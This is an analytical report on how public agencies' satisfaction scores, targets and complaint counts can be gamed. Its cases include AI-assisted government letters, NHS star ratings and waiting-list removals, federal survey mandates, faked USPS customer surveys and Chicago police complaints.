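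In a US experiment described in the GovLab's *Conversing with Congress*, Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch compared people's trust in legislators' replies to constituents when the replies were written with different amounts of help from AI, written by humans, or generic boilerplate. They also varied whether people knew that AI had been involved. The GovLab concludes that generative AI increases constituents' trust by making replies more personal and responsive. However, boilerplate is a low standard to beat, and a letter that addresses a person's actual question improves the service as well as being more pleasing.

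The same is true of clarity in the Chinese study. A rewritten letter that helps someone understand which document is missing from their application improves the service. Adding only warmth changes the presentation, and most people would probably not mind learning that software had made a letter politer. But it would be manipulation if an agency kept a sentence of sympathy because it made people less likely to dispute a refusal. The wording might be identical in both cases, and a satisfaction score would not show whether it was there for politeness or to discourage disputes.

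Zhang and Nie also tested AI on messages from citizens to government. The 214 civil servants who judged the messages found the AI-modified versions clearer, more respectful and easier to deal with. This could help people who write badly or are too angry to explain what happened. But Zhang and Nie point out that an unpolished message can carry real signs of urgency or grievance, and they found no consistent evidence that the AI versions conveyed urgency better. They think fears of AI flattening emotion may be overstated, but accept that what officials find easy to process may not capture the value of a citizen's spontaneous voice. If software softened every furious letter about a closed clinic, officials might miss how serious the problem was.

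### One exposure and many

Most of these experiments measured what people said a few minutes after seeing one video, figure or letter, and the effects may not last. Thau, Mikkelsen and Favero cite work by Marvel in which information about performance changed people's views of a service only very briefly. They also cite a study that followed the same people over time and found a weak, short-lived link between expectations and satisfaction. The Boston app's effect on requests lasted longer, at 11 months, but residents there could see real repairs.

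Even a short-lived effect can raise an agency's score if the agency sends its survey straight after the message. The score would rise each time even if nobody's lasting opinion of the agency changed. The effect of receiving many soothing letters is much less clear. People might stop noticing the tone, come to expect it and resent its absence, or gradually trust the agency more than it deserves. Experiments that show people only one message cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

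These experiments also provide little evidence about people who have lost something important. A respondent who imagines a complaint, or reads about a hospital they have not visited, has no benefit to recover and no appeal deadline. An agency could test whether pleasant wording weakens contestability by sending real refusals in two versions, one worded more kindly but both with the same reasons and appeal instructions, and counting how many people with good cases appealed. The kinder letter might raise satisfaction while reducing the number of successful appeals.

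## The English health service under targets

From 2001 to 2005, the British government gave each hospital in England an annual public rating of zero to three stars. The chief executive of a hospital with no stars could lose their job. Taxpayers fund the National Health Service (NHS), which treats patients mostly free of charge, and long waits had been a problem for 40 years. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared the improvements that hospitals reported with evidence of how managers achieved them, and called the regime "targets and terror". The most important targets concerned waiting times rather than satisfaction, but the regime is the best-documented case of how public managers behave when a published score can end their careers.

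### Stars and sackings

The organisations that run NHS hospitals and ambulances are called trusts. Each trust's star rating combined about 50 targets and indicators, with a few key targets counting most. Trusts with three stars earned more freedom from central oversight.

In *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, Bevan and Hamblin (2009) report that the health secretary called the first 12 hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004 the Sun newspaper ran a two-page spread attacking the bosses of nine such hospitals. The shame also reached junior staff at one hospital with no stars, where nurses asked for changing rooms because people were accosting them in the street when they wore their uniforms.

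### Two assumptions and three kinds of gaming

Bevan and Hood argue that a government that relies on targets makes two assumptions, one of which is that the part of a service it measures can stand for the whole. A few measures are "dials", which anyone can read directly, but most are "tin openers", such as hospital death rates, which only show that something needs investigating. Much of what hospitals do had no usable measure at all. A trust could therefore earn three stars while one of its departments gave scandalously poor care, and one study found no relationship between hospitals' stars and the quality of their adult critical care.

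The government also assumes that gaming will stay limited. That requires most managers to be honest and to remain so once their jobs depend on the figures. Bevan and Hood doubted that honest managers would stay honest, because they learn that not gaming puts them at a disadvantage.

Scholars of the Soviet economy had already described three ways in which factory directors gamed their production targets. One, known as the ratchet effect, arises when planners base next year's target on this year's result. A director who beat the plan by 25% would face a much harder plan the next year, so a sensible director beat it by only about 5%. Researchers found the same effect in NHS cost targets in the 1990s.

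The threshold effect occurs when everyone aims for the same fixed standard. An emergency department that usually treats people within two hours gains nothing from its speed under a four-hour target, so its managers can let waits lengthen. Planners can discourage this by basing each target on past performance, but that strengthens the ratchet effect.

Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of something important that nobody measures, as Soviet factories did when they neglected quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts this. A voter raised an example with Tony Blair during the 2005 election campaign. Family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours, and many patients could not book further ahead.

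### Shorter waits

The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April to June 2004, even though more people were using the departments. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, found evidence that the shorter stays had made patients more satisfied, so satisfaction in this case seems to have followed a real improvement.

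By March 2003, almost no patients on England's waiting list for planned hospital admission had waited over a year, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

Ambulance services had a target of responding within eight minutes to 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening. Bevan and Hamblin report that 3 of 32 English services met it in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 in 2004–05. The government chose this target because of evidence that meeting it could prevent up to 1,800 heart attack deaths a year among people under 75.

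### How managers met the targets

Some of the ambulance services' reported improvement was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. If staff record times honestly, the number of responses should fall gradually as the minutes pass. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine minutes. Services also classified calls differently, with some putting less than 10% of emergency calls in the most urgent category and others more than half.

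Less urgent calls had a target too, but it counted for less in the ratings. The number of services meeting it fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 11 in 2003–04, while the number meeting the eight-minute target rose from 13 to 22.

Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. The extra staff helped patients, but only for that period. Other hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of treating them within four hours, which may have delayed those ambulances in reaching other seriously ill people. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find emergency patients a bed, and some responded by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

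The worst documented harm happened in the eye department of a major hospital. Its waiting-time target covered new patients' first appointments but not follow-ups. The hospital met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood think the true number is probably higher. New patients surveyed after their first appointment might have given excellent satisfaction scores, because the hospital was seeing them sooner.

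Nobody knows how common gaming was, because no one systematically audited the figures. In 2002 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, spot-checked 41 trusts. It found reporting errors at 19 and evidence that three had deliberately misreported their waiting lists. Bevan and Hood conclude that a significant minority of trusts gamed their targets, with estimates ranging from 7% to 33% depending on the study. They point out that ministers had little reason to look harder, because good figures made the government look successful too.

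### What emergency patients reported

According to official figures, 96% of emergency patients in 2004–05 spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a survey run by the health regulator said they had. There was a similar gap two years earlier, when the official figure was 90% at 139 of the 158 hospital trusts, but 69% of patients surveyed reported a stay of under four hours.

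Bevan and Hood call these "apparent discrepancies" and do not estimate how much of the gap came from gaming. Some of it may have had innocent causes, since people in pain may overestimate their wait and those who waited longest may have been keener to answer the survey. The National Audit Office also found weaknesses in how hospitals recorded time, partly because some of their computer systems were over ten years old. But a patient left in an ambulance outside for an hour would reasonably count that hour, and their answer would then be more accurate than the hospital's record.

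The survey also supports part of the official account. The share of patients reporting a stay of under four hours rose by eight percentage points in two years, so many patients probably did get faster treatment.

Patients' answers were a useful check because the four-hour target relied on hospitals' own records. Managers who wanted to meet the target had a reason to alter those records but little reason to influence what patients told the regulator. The survey also asked how long patients had waited rather than how they felt about it. A kind nurse might earn a good rating after a six-hour wait, but would be less likely to convince the patient that it had lasted three hours.

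Without such a check, Bevan and Hood explain, officials cannot distinguish between four situations in which a target appears to have been met. Suppose a hospital reports that 96% of its emergency patients left within four hours:

- It may have treated them faster while doing the rest of its work just as well.
- It may have treated them faster by cancelling operations that no target covered.
- It may have kept them in ambulances outside, so that its clock started later but they waited just as long.
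- It may have missed the target and changed the records.

Asking emergency patients how long they waited could expose the ambulance queue and the altered records. It would not reveal the cancelled operations, because emergency patients would not know about them. Someone would have to ask the people whose operations the hospital had cancelled.

### England and the rest of the United Kingdom

Bevan and Hamblin accept that star ratings encouraged gaming but defend them by comparing England with its neighbours. Wales had the same ambulance target as England, but its service faced no public censure for missing it. When the service kept missing the 75% target, the government lowered it to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005. An English service below 65% would have received no stars.

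They argue that managers respond when poor results damage their organisation's reputation. They cite an experiment in Wisconsin by Judith Hibbard and colleagues, who published a report ranking 24 hospitals, gave a second group of hospitals a private report and a third group no report. The hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve, even though patients did not move from low-ranked to high-ranked hospitals and the hospitals' managers had not expected them to.

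Scotland had tried a gentler approach, for years publishing comparisons of hospitals' death and readmission rates while stating that they were not a league table. Evaluators found that hospital staff rarely used them, partly because they doubted the data. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that managers are unlikely to take a measure seriously if nobody has a reason to game it. The same would probably apply to satisfaction scores used only to find faults.

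The comparison between countries is not a controlled experiment. England introduced targets, public shaming and threats to managers' jobs together, and Bevan and Hamblin say that separating the effects of shame and job threats needs further research. Extra money is a less likely explanation for England's lead, because funding remained broadly similar across the four countries, according to LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*. Scotland's published figures left out many waiting patients, but that would have made England's lead look smaller.

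Gwyn Bevan also had a stake in the system, since he led the health regulator's work on developing the ratings. But he did not support it uncritically, and he co-wrote the standard account of how managers gamed the ratings. Scotland later caught up with England after strengthening accountability for meeting its own targets, which supports his argument.

According to LSE's summary of Bevan's research, targets with sanctions can work when they accurately measure something important and are hard to manipulate. The summary's example is ambulance response times, which is surprising because a third of English ambulance trusts had "corrected" theirs.

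Waits in England did get shorter under targets, so targets can produce real improvements as well as false figures. But the blinded patients show that a hospital can meet its targets without serving its patients well. This one case cannot establish how often managers will game a different measure, such as a satisfaction score. It also cannot settle whether star ratings did more good than harm, because nobody measured all the harm.

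### Patients who leave the waiting list

Long waits have since returned. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that nearly 192,000 patients had been waiting over a year by July 2025, according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025). Hospitals were treating only 59% of patients within 18 weeks, against a standard of 92%.

The NHS met an interim target of 65% for 2025–26, but experts told HSJ, a trade journal for health managers, that most of the improvement in the final month came from a record number of "unreported removals", cases that leave the waiting list without the hospital reporting them as completed. Hospitals may have removed a duplicate record, a patient who no longer needs treatment, or one who missed a first appointment. Some of these patients have been treated, but Nuffield Trust's *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* explains that nobody can work out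 how many from public data.

A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026) puts the year's removals from waiting lists at 21.8 million, of which 3.18 million were unreported. Hospitals receive £33 for each patient they remove by "validating", or checking, their lists, and some of the patients removed had failed to answer text messages, according to LBC. An opposition MP's submission to the Office for Statistics Regulation, which published it as *Annex Waiting Lists and Unreported Removals* (2026), puts the year's validation payments at £32.5 million. That would cover almost a million removals, but the health department says it does not hold the number centrally.

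The government has a reasonable defence. A minister said, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Surgery* (2026), that validation is routine and that clinicians oversee it. Unreported removals are also not new, and their share of all removals has fallen from an average of 17% before the pandemic to 14% since 2021, according to NHS England's *Unreported Removals Summary* (2026).

Unreported removals can still have a large effect on the size of the waiting list. *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour*, a Sky News analysis carried by Vibe 107.6, compared Labour's first 18 months in office with the previous 18 months. Extra unreported removals explained about 17% of the list's change from growing to shrinking, and more clinical activity explained the rest. Yet without those extra removals, the list would have fallen by only 110,000 instead of 330,000.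 It would therefore be true for a minister to credit doctors and nurses with most of the turnaround and for a critic to attribute two thirds of the fall to unreported removals. So many people join and leave the list each year that a small change in removals can greatly affect its length.

The waiting list gets shorter by one whether the hospital deletes a duplicate, which makes the list more accurate, or removes someone who still needs a hip operation but missed a text message, which makes it less accurate. According to the MP's submission, there are no figures on why each patient was removed, whether anyone told them, or whether they later got their place back. Patients who do not know that the hospital has removed them cannot contest the decision. NHS England planned to study the reasons for removals in the summer and autumn of 2026.

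### The new league tables

The government brought back public rankings in September 2025, this time publishing them every quarter. Nuffield Trust's *New league tables of limited use to patients* (2025) quotes the think tank's head, who described the rankings as a major part of the government's effort to win back public faith when only one in five people were satisfied with the NHS. She also warned that the rankings leave out many clinical outcomes.

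Under NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27*, each trust gets an average score from 1 (best) to 4, which places it in one of four segments. Good trusts can gain more freedom over capital spending. Persistently poor ones can face enforcement action, and their senior managers can lose pay rises.

The scoring manual creates a threshold effect. For many measures, every trust that meets the standard scores 1.00, while the best-performing trust that misses it scores 2.00. If the standard is 80%, a trust that moves from 79.9% to 80% improves its score by at least a full point, but gains nothing more by reaching 95%. NHS England prefers scoring methods with fixed standards because they make improvement easier to demonstrate.

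The old problem of treating a part as the whole has also returned. The King's Fund, another health think tank, points out that one trust in Manchester runs ten hospitals, so readers can learn little about any one of them from the trust's single rank. A whole trust's rank can also be very uncertain. NHS England's own guide to the tables gives the example of a trust that could rank anywhere from 3rd to 90th. An analysis by the Health Foundation, a charity that studies health care, concluded that the tables need to be simpler and more consistent, as summarised in TRFT Library & Knowledge Service's *Snakes and ladders* (2026). NHS England has meanwhile increased the number of measures for hospital trusts from 23 to 35, according to Patient Safety Learning (2026). It collects some measures without scoring them, including the number of patients cared for in corridors.

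Pat satisfaction counts towards a hospital trust's score through a survey of people who have stayed in hospital. The survey is one measure among many, so a trust that went from the worst possible result to the best would improve its average by only about 0.1, while segment 2 is 0.4 points wide. Managers therefore have little reason to manipulate patients' answers. If the survey counted for much more, they would have a stronger reason, and the survey would become a less reliable check on the hospitals' own figures.

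## United States federal agencies: survey mandates and an audit of manipulated scores

Hospital managers in England had little reason to influence patients' survey answers, but in the United States some postal employees answered their own customer surveys, and some managers told them to. The Postal Service's inspector general published an audit of the practice in September 2026. By then the White House was requiring other major federal services to survey their customers and report the results every quarter.

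### The survey rules

In December 2021, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14058, whose title gives its purpose as improving federal services "to rebuild trust in government". The Government Service Delivery Improvement Act, which became law in January 2025, makes the head of each agency responsible for its services and requires the White House budget office to set common standards and measures. The budget office turns these duties into instructions in Section 280 of Circular A-11, its guide to preparing the federal budget.

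In the 2025 edition of Section 280, OMB defines customer experience as people's perceptions of, and overall satisfaction with, their contacts with an agency. An agency can therefore improve customer experience by changing perceptions alone. OMB treats measures of customer experience as no less important than financial and operational ones. Section 280 defines service delivery separately, as what an agency or its contractors do to provide a benefit or service, but the quarterly data it requires are survey answers.

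"High impact service providers" must conduct surveys. OMB selects them because they serve many people or greatly affect those they serve. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 37 of them in *Federal Customer Experience* (2025). They include the airport security service, the veterans' hospitals and the part of the State Department that issues passports.

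Every spring, each provider assesses its own capacity to improve customer experience. In summer it agrees with OMB on at least one priority service, and in September it submits an action plan with its budget request. It must also survey people who use the priority service and send OMB the results by the last business day of January, April, July and October. OMB combines the results across government and publishes them.

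A provider must survey people at one or more important points in the process. If it chooses only one, OMB wants the survey at or near the end, when people can judge the whole process. But like the benefits office's rule of surveying only completed cases, a single late survey leaves out people who never get that far. OMB encourages but does not require surveys at several stages, which would reach some of them.

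OMB also supplies the wording of the questions, the possible answers and the rules for which question comes next. Providers may use another model if it has worked well for them, but for the quarterly report OMB accepts only data that match its guidelines. This prevents some of the tricks that experimenters have found, such as reordering the questions to improve a reported score. As another check, federal paperwork law requires approval for each survey under a general clearance that departments renew every three years.

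These controls apply to the questionnaire, not to the letters or queues that an agency could adjust to raise its score. Section 280 also has no procedure for checking that survey respondents are customers, which matters given what happened at the Postal Service.

OMB similarly wants agencies that work together on a project to develop prototypes quickly, test them in pilots and expand the ones that achieve "measurable and desired outcomes". This is a good way to find a shorter form or a clearer website. But if the measured outcome were a satisfaction score, it would also select any prototype that pleased people without helping them.

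### The question about trust

OMB's standard survey has asked people whether they agree with the statement that the contact "increased my trust" in the agency. The 2025 edition of Section 280 contains no survey questions and leaves the wording to separate guidelines, which OMB can change without issuing a new circular. Agencies now have to ask about trust only if the current guidelines require it.

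The statement is a poor measure of how much people trust an agency because it is about a change in trust. A veteran whose trust in the benefits office rises from 2 out of 10 to 3 after a helpful phone call should agree that the call increased her trust. Another veteran, who has trusted the office at 9 for years and still does, should disagree. If all of an office's clients were like the first veteran, it would get a perfect score on this question even though their average trust was only 3.

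People may not answer the trust question literally. Few people remember how much they trusted a passport agency last month, and someone pleased with a new passport may agree just to show they are satisfied. The answers would then mostly duplicate the satisfaction score. OMB could reduce the problem by asking some people how much they trust the agency before they apply and others afterwards, and comparing the two groups.

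### What GAO could not find out

GAO reviewed the information OMB collected from the 37 providers from 2022 to 2024, which consisted of the providers' assessments of their own capacity and their plans for improvement. GAO concluded that OMB could not use this information to judge the providers' progress. OMB also added, removed or revised assessment questions from year to year.

One goal of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) was for every provider to have the talent it needed for customer-experience work by the end of fiscal year 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that OMB had not said what skills had to change or how to measure the result. A provider could report that it had enough designers, but OMB could not tell from that whether the public was better served.

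In 2024, 22 of the 37 providers reported in the assessments that they included customer-experience measures in their senior executives' performance plans, which attached personal consequences to the results. Twenty-two providers, not necessarily the same ones, reported that their priority services collected data on how long customers took to complete them. The other 15 did not report collecting this simple record, which would help an outsider check whether a rising score reflected a faster service.

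Some of the planned improvements were real and easy to verify. The Farm Service Agency, which lends to farmers, said it had cut its direct loan application from 29 pages to 13 and roughly halved the average time to complete it. Between 67% and 71% of the actions providers planned for each year from 2023 to 2025 were digital, and these would do less for people who cannot use a website. But some providers also planned non-digital improvements, such as letting airport passengers give feedback in person.

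GAO recommended that OMB set numerical targets and deadlines. OMB did not comment on the draft, and the 2025 edition of Section 280 sets deadlines for each step but no numerical target for improving services. GAO is right that nobody can judge progress towards an undefined goal. But a numerical target, whether for satisfaction or for waiting times, could also encourage gaming like that in English hospitals, so OMB would need outside checks.

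### How postal employees answered their own surveys

The Postal Service collects satisfaction scores under a different law, the Postal Accountability and Enhancement Act, and reports them each year to the Postal Regulatory Commission. Some of these scores come from a system called Customer 360, which sends customers a survey after a post office resolves their request. The system combines the answers into scores for the post office, its district, its larger area and the whole country.

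Bureaucracy Times' *USPS and Its Own Inspector General Disagree on Basic Facts* (2026), a detailed commentary on the inspector general's audit, reports that the system sent 5.5 million survey invitations in the 2025 fiscal year and received 1.2 million responses, a rate of about 22%. The satisfaction score had for years been between the high thirties and the high forties. It was the lowest of the Postal Service's customer measures, so managers had plenty of room to raise it.

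The inspector general's report, *Customer Survey Integrity*, published on September 15, 2026, describes two schemes. In one, which operated nationwide, employees submitted invented customer problems through the "Email Us" form on the Postal Service's website, entering a personal email address. Once a request was marked as resolved, the system sent the survey to that address, and the employee filled it in. The auditors identified about 119,000 surveys at high risk of having come from this scheme.

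How far 119,000 false surveys would raise the national score depends on when employees submitted them. Suppose 40% of real customers are satisfied, and every false survey reports satisfaction. If *f* is the share of false surveys, the score becomes

40 × (1 − f) + 100 × f = 40 + 60f

If all 119,000 came in one year with 1.2 million responses, *f* would be about 10% and the score would be 46. If they were spread over three such years, *f* would average 3.3% and the score about 42. Cheating would create a false upward trend only if it grew from year to year. If employees submitted the same number each year, the score would be too high in all three years but would not rise.

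The Postal Service told its regulator that customer satisfaction rose 5% between the 2023 and 2025 financial years. Just The News' *Postal workers entrusted with ballots, paychecks faked their own customer satisfaction surveys* attributes the whole increase to manipulation. Federal News Network's *Postal Service employee manipulation schemes impacted customer service scores, report finds* (2026) says only that manipulation contributed to it. The second account is safer, because "high risk" does not mean proven and some of the increase may have come from better service.

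The other scheme was a "booster campaign", concentrated in the Postal Service's WestPac Area. Employees there logged routine contacts as new service requests, even though there was nothing left to resolve. Handing over someone's mail, for instance, was recorded as a "walk-in service request". Each request generated another survey for employees to manipulate. Walk-in requests in the affected district rose by roughly 3,200%, and one post office raised its score by more than 21%.

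A post office could get much of this gain without filling in any surveys itself. Suppose it usually surveys people with lost parcels and similar problems, 40% of whom are satisfied, and then also starts surveying people who have just picked up their mail, 90% of whom are satisfied. If the new group made up one sixth of responses, the score would rise from 40 to about 48, an increase of roughly 21%, even if every answer were honest and the people with lost parcels were no happier. The benefits office raised its score by leaving out unhappy clients, and a post office can raise its own by adding easily satisfied customers.

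The booster campaign also distorted the records that an auditor might use to check the satisfaction score. A district with 33 times as many resolved requests looks busy and helpful. An auditor who saw that both its score and its count of resolved requests had risen might conclude that each confirmed the other.

At least 83 postmasters, managers and supervisors had manipulated scores or told their employees to. Campbell had predicted that opinion surveys would have their own equivalent of ballot-box stuffing, and the "Email Us" scheme was almost exactly that. Customer 360 accepted an email address where a polling station would have checked each person's name against a list of voters.

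Just The News also reports that manipulation continued after one scheme was discovered. Blocking employees' personal email addresses would stop one method, but a manager under the same pressure could switch to another, such as logging more walk-in requests.

### The link to bonuses

The Postal Service has tied customer surveys to pay for years. *Postal Customer Satisfaction*, an older guide by its Office of Inspector General, describes an index built from four surveys of business customers, callers to the helpline, people receiving deliveries and people visiting post offices. The Postal Service counted the index towards pay-for-performance and sent it to Congress and the regulator. Federal News Network reported at the time that the bonuses went to executives and administrative workers.

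Customer 360 was not one of those four surveys, so the guide does not prove that its scores affected anyone's bonus. Bureaucracy Times treats the audit as an example of what happens when performance measures are attached to bonuses, which is plausible. But even without a bonus, a postmaster might worry about how the office's score compared with others in the district, and the case is consistent with either motive. English hospital managers, for example, responded to public shame as well as threats to their jobs.

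Knowing which motive mattered more would help the Postal Service choose a remedy. It could remove the score from pay decisions if employees cheated for bonuses, but that would not relieve the pressure if they cheated because district managers demanded higher numbers every week.

### Management rejects the audit

Three senior postal officials replied on September 1, 2026, two weeks before the report came out. They said management "strongly disagrees" with the audit's single finding and rejected all six recommendations.

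Their strongest objection was that the auditors' filter probably produced many false positives. This is possible, because postal workers also receive mail and have real complaints, and an employee might enter their own email address for an elderly customer who has none. Management said it could not check the 119,000 surveys because the inspector general would not share the files that identified them.

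The inspector general answered that the Postal Service had used similar filters in its own analysis of the WestPac Area early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. That analysis flagged 126 employees, of whom the inspector general had already independently identified 116. The 92% overlap is good evidence that the two teams were finding the same people, but weaker evidence that those people were cheating, since two similar filters could wrongly flag the same innocent employees. It also cannot show what share of the 119,000 surveys nationwide were false.

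Management and the inspector general also disagree about what happened in March 2024. Management says it reported the manipulation of email addresses to the inspector general, asked for help and was refused. The inspector general denies refusing and says investigators sent the administrative part of the complaint back to the Postal Service and passed the wider problem to the audit office, which led to this audit. Bureaucracy Times points out that the correspondence could settle the question, but neither side had published it by late September.

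Both accounts agree that postal management knew of some manipulation by March 2024, so the audit was not how the organisation first learned of the problem. Officials can accept that some employees cheated and still defend the overall score as accurate, but their case would be stronger if they had warned readers about the uncertainty in the score.

Management's rejection also tells an outsider little about whether this audit is right, because management often disputes the inspector general's findings. Bureaucracy Times' *The Postal Watchdog Reported Its Wins* (2026) calculates that management declined to disallow about 97% of the $755 million in costs that auditors had questioned between April and September 2026. In an audit of contracts, for example, management and the auditors disagreed about whether missing descriptions on invoices made payments unsupported.

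The inspector general's records can be disputed too. Another audit examined post office visits that brought in no money, such as mail pickups and changes of address. It found that 36% exceeded their time targets, including one parcel pickup that ran 380 minutes over its 98-second target. It seems more likely that a clerk forgot to close the transaction than that a customer waited over six hours. The year's total of such visits ranges from 455 million to 503 million across the Postal Service's own data sources. A regulator would have to correct these service records before using them in place of satisfaction scores.

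An outside body could settle much of the argument over the surveys by drawing 400 of the 119,000 at random and checking whether each one matched a real customer with a real problem. This would estimate the share of false surveys to within about five percentage points, without giving postal managers a list of every suspected employee. As of late November, the audit was still among 17 reports with recommendations in dispute. Bureaucracy Times found it in an appendix to the inspector general's latest report to Congress, whose main text did not mention it.

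### Scores from outside the agency

The Postal Service pays a survey company to ask households and smaller businesses across the country about their deliveries. USPS OIG's audit *Postal Service Customer Experience* (2023) found that the results had missed the Postal Service's own targets in five of the previous six years. An employee can invent a request on a website, but would find it harder to add false responses to a survey whose participants an outside company chooses. The missed targets do not prove that nobody influenced the answers, but they do show that the survey can produce results unfavorable to the Postal Service.

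The American Customer Satisfaction Index is even more independent. It is a private survey that asks people similar questions about companies and public agencies. Its score for federal services fell in 2026, after the government had cut its workforce. The fall is consistent with fewer staff causing longer queues and slower decisions, so satisfaction scores seem to be informative when the people being judged do not collect them.

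The timing suggests, but does not prove, that scores fell because the cuts worsened service. Some people may have rated agencies lower because they opposed the cuts, even if their own applications went smoothly. Others may have read about delays and expected to face them. A better test would compare agencies that lost many employees with those that lost few, and check whether satisfaction fell most where waiting times and errors rose most. If scores fell equally at all agencies, political opposition would be a more likely explanation than worse service.

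An outside index can also help identify agencies whose own scores need checking. If a post office's internal score rose by 21% while an independent survey of the same area stayed flat, the regulator would have a reason to examine its requests. The two surveys ask different people different questions, so they need not agree exactly, and a widening gap would be more informative than a steady one. This would work only if managers could not influence the outside survey and it included enough people from each area.

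### Why satisfaction and trust can move apart

Reported satisfaction with the Postal Service rose between 2023 and 2025, but Americans' trust in the federal government remained low, at 27% in the survey that used the OECD's question. Part of the reported increase was false, but even a real increase would not necessarily have raised trust in the government.

Trust questions cover everything the government does. A man may be grateful to the clerk who renewed his passport but appalled by a war, and the passport agency cannot change his opinion of the war by improving its form.

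People may also fail to connect a good service with the federal government. GAO explains that some of the services on OMB's list reach people through state or local offices. Someone who receives a federally funded benefit at a county office might credit the county, so the federal government would gain no trust from the better service it paid for.

Party loyalty can push trust in the opposite direction from satisfaction. Suppose half the country supports cutting the federal workforce and half opposes it, and 30% of each half trusts the government. After the cuts, trust rises to 40% among supporters and falls to 20% among opponents, so the national figure stays at 30%. Both groups also wait longer on the phone, and their satisfaction falls. A minister or president who looked only at the national trust figure would see no change, while the satisfaction score would correctly show that service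 had worsened.

Trust can also fall for good reasons unrelated to a person's own experience. The Danish agency's satisfaction score held steady after news of the embezzlement broke. An American whose letters always arrive on time might give the Postal Service a high rating and still trust it less after learning that its employees had answered their own surveys. To win back that person's trust, an agency would have to let an outsider check its figures rather than just speed up its counter service.

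## Complaint records and the incentive to discourage complaints

The postal employees who wanted a higher satisfaction score had to produce favourable answers, but an office that wants fewer complaints only needs people to stop complaining. People may stop because the service has improved or because complaining has become too slow, risky or futile.

### Why a complaint count is ambiguous

The number of complaints depends on how many problems there are and how likely each one is to reach the record:

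complaints = problems × chance that a problem leads to a recorded complaint

If a benefits office makes 1,000 mistakes in a year and a fifth of them lead to a recorded complaint, it records 200 complaints. If it records 150 the next year, it may have made fewer mistakes, a smaller share of its mistakes may have led to recorded complaints, or both.

| What happened in the second year | Mistakes | Chance of a recorded complaint | Complaints |
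|---|---|---|---|
| Staff made fewer mistakes | 750 | 20% | 150 |
| The office cut the hours of its complaints line | 1,000 | 15% | 150 |
| Service got worse and clients gave up hope of redress | 1,500 | 10% | 150 |

An official who sees only the last column can't tell whether the office made 250 fewer mistakes or 500 more.

A complaint is recorded only if a client tries to complain and gets through, and the agency writes it down. If half of the affected clients try, half of those get through, and the agency records 80% of the complaints it receives, the chance of a recorded complaint is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%. If each of these shares fell by a tenth, the number of recorded complaints would fall by 27%, even if the agency made just as many mistakes.

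An office rewarded for recording few complaints gains as much from keeping a complaint off the record as from preventing a mistake. It can also do this by accident. A manager might shorten the complaints line's hours to save money, see the number of complaints fall, and believe that the service has improved.

The formula leaves out complaints about problems that never happened, so a rising count can also mislead. Van de Walle notes that some people complain hoping for faster treatment or a service they are not entitled to, and that stressed officials may find it easiest to give in.

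### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a worsening organisation by leaving, which he called exit, or by speaking up, which he called voice. He developed the idea after experiencing Nigeria's railways, which continued to perform badly despite competition from lorries. He argued that the customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain, while public money covered the lost fares.

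A supermarket that sells stale bread loses sales even if no customer complains. A benefits office usually has no competitor, and clients who give up go without money they are owed, which may even help the office's budget. The office therefore has to rely on complaints for the warning that a shop gets from lost sales. But these clients also have the most to fear from complaining, because they will need the same office again next month.

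Complaint counts can be even harder to interpret when some people can leave a service. Van de Walle explains that parents who can afford a private school may take their children out of a failing public one, though they still pay for it through their taxes. If those parents also wrote the most letters, complaints about the school will fall after they leave.

### The longer trip to complain in Chicago

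Researchers can rarely count problems that nobody reported, but they can look for cases where complaining became harder or easier for reasons unrelated to the number of problems. In *Going the Extra Mile*, Ba (2020) found such a case in Chicago.

People there could start a complaint against a police officer by phone, post or internet. From the end of 2010, they also had to visit the oversight agency's only office and sign a sworn statement. If they did not, the agency ended the investigation, classed the allegation as "not sustained" and left no record of it in the officer's disciplinary history.

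In December 2011 the office moved about five miles, from the South Side to the Near West Side. The new office had no subway service, while two lines had served the old one. The move lengthened the trip for many Black residents of the South Side and shortened it for people in some wealthier areas. Ba used 6,763 civilian complaints about incidents between January 2011 and July 2014 to compare how signing rates changed in places that were now farther from the office and places that were now nearer.

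On average, 46% of complainants signed. An extra 3.6 miles lowered the chance of signing by 8.6%, or about four percentage points. The drop was smaller for serious allegations such as excessive force (6.2%) than for complaints that police had failed to help (16.3%), for instance by responding slowly to an emergency call. Among Black complainants who said police had failed to help them, only 25% signed on average, and the extra distance lowered the chance of signing by about ten percentage points. The effect was close to zero for white complainants.

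As a check, Ba reran the analysis as if the office had moved in May 2011. The estimated effects were small and not statistically significant, which supports the view that the real move caused the change. But the distances are approximate because the data include the location of each incident rather than the complainant's home. The data also cover only people who started a complaint, and the trip may have discouraged others from starting one.

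Resignation is a more plausible reason than indifference for the low signing rate among Black complainants. Investigators upheld 2.7% of their allegations of rights violations, compared with 11.1% for Hispanic and 30.4% for white complainants. Indifference is unlikely because Ba's model implies that Black complainants would give up about twice as much time as others to complete a complaint.

Use-of-force incidents in non-white areas also rose with distance from the office. A police chief who looked only at completed complaints could have concluded that conduct was improving in places where police were using more force.

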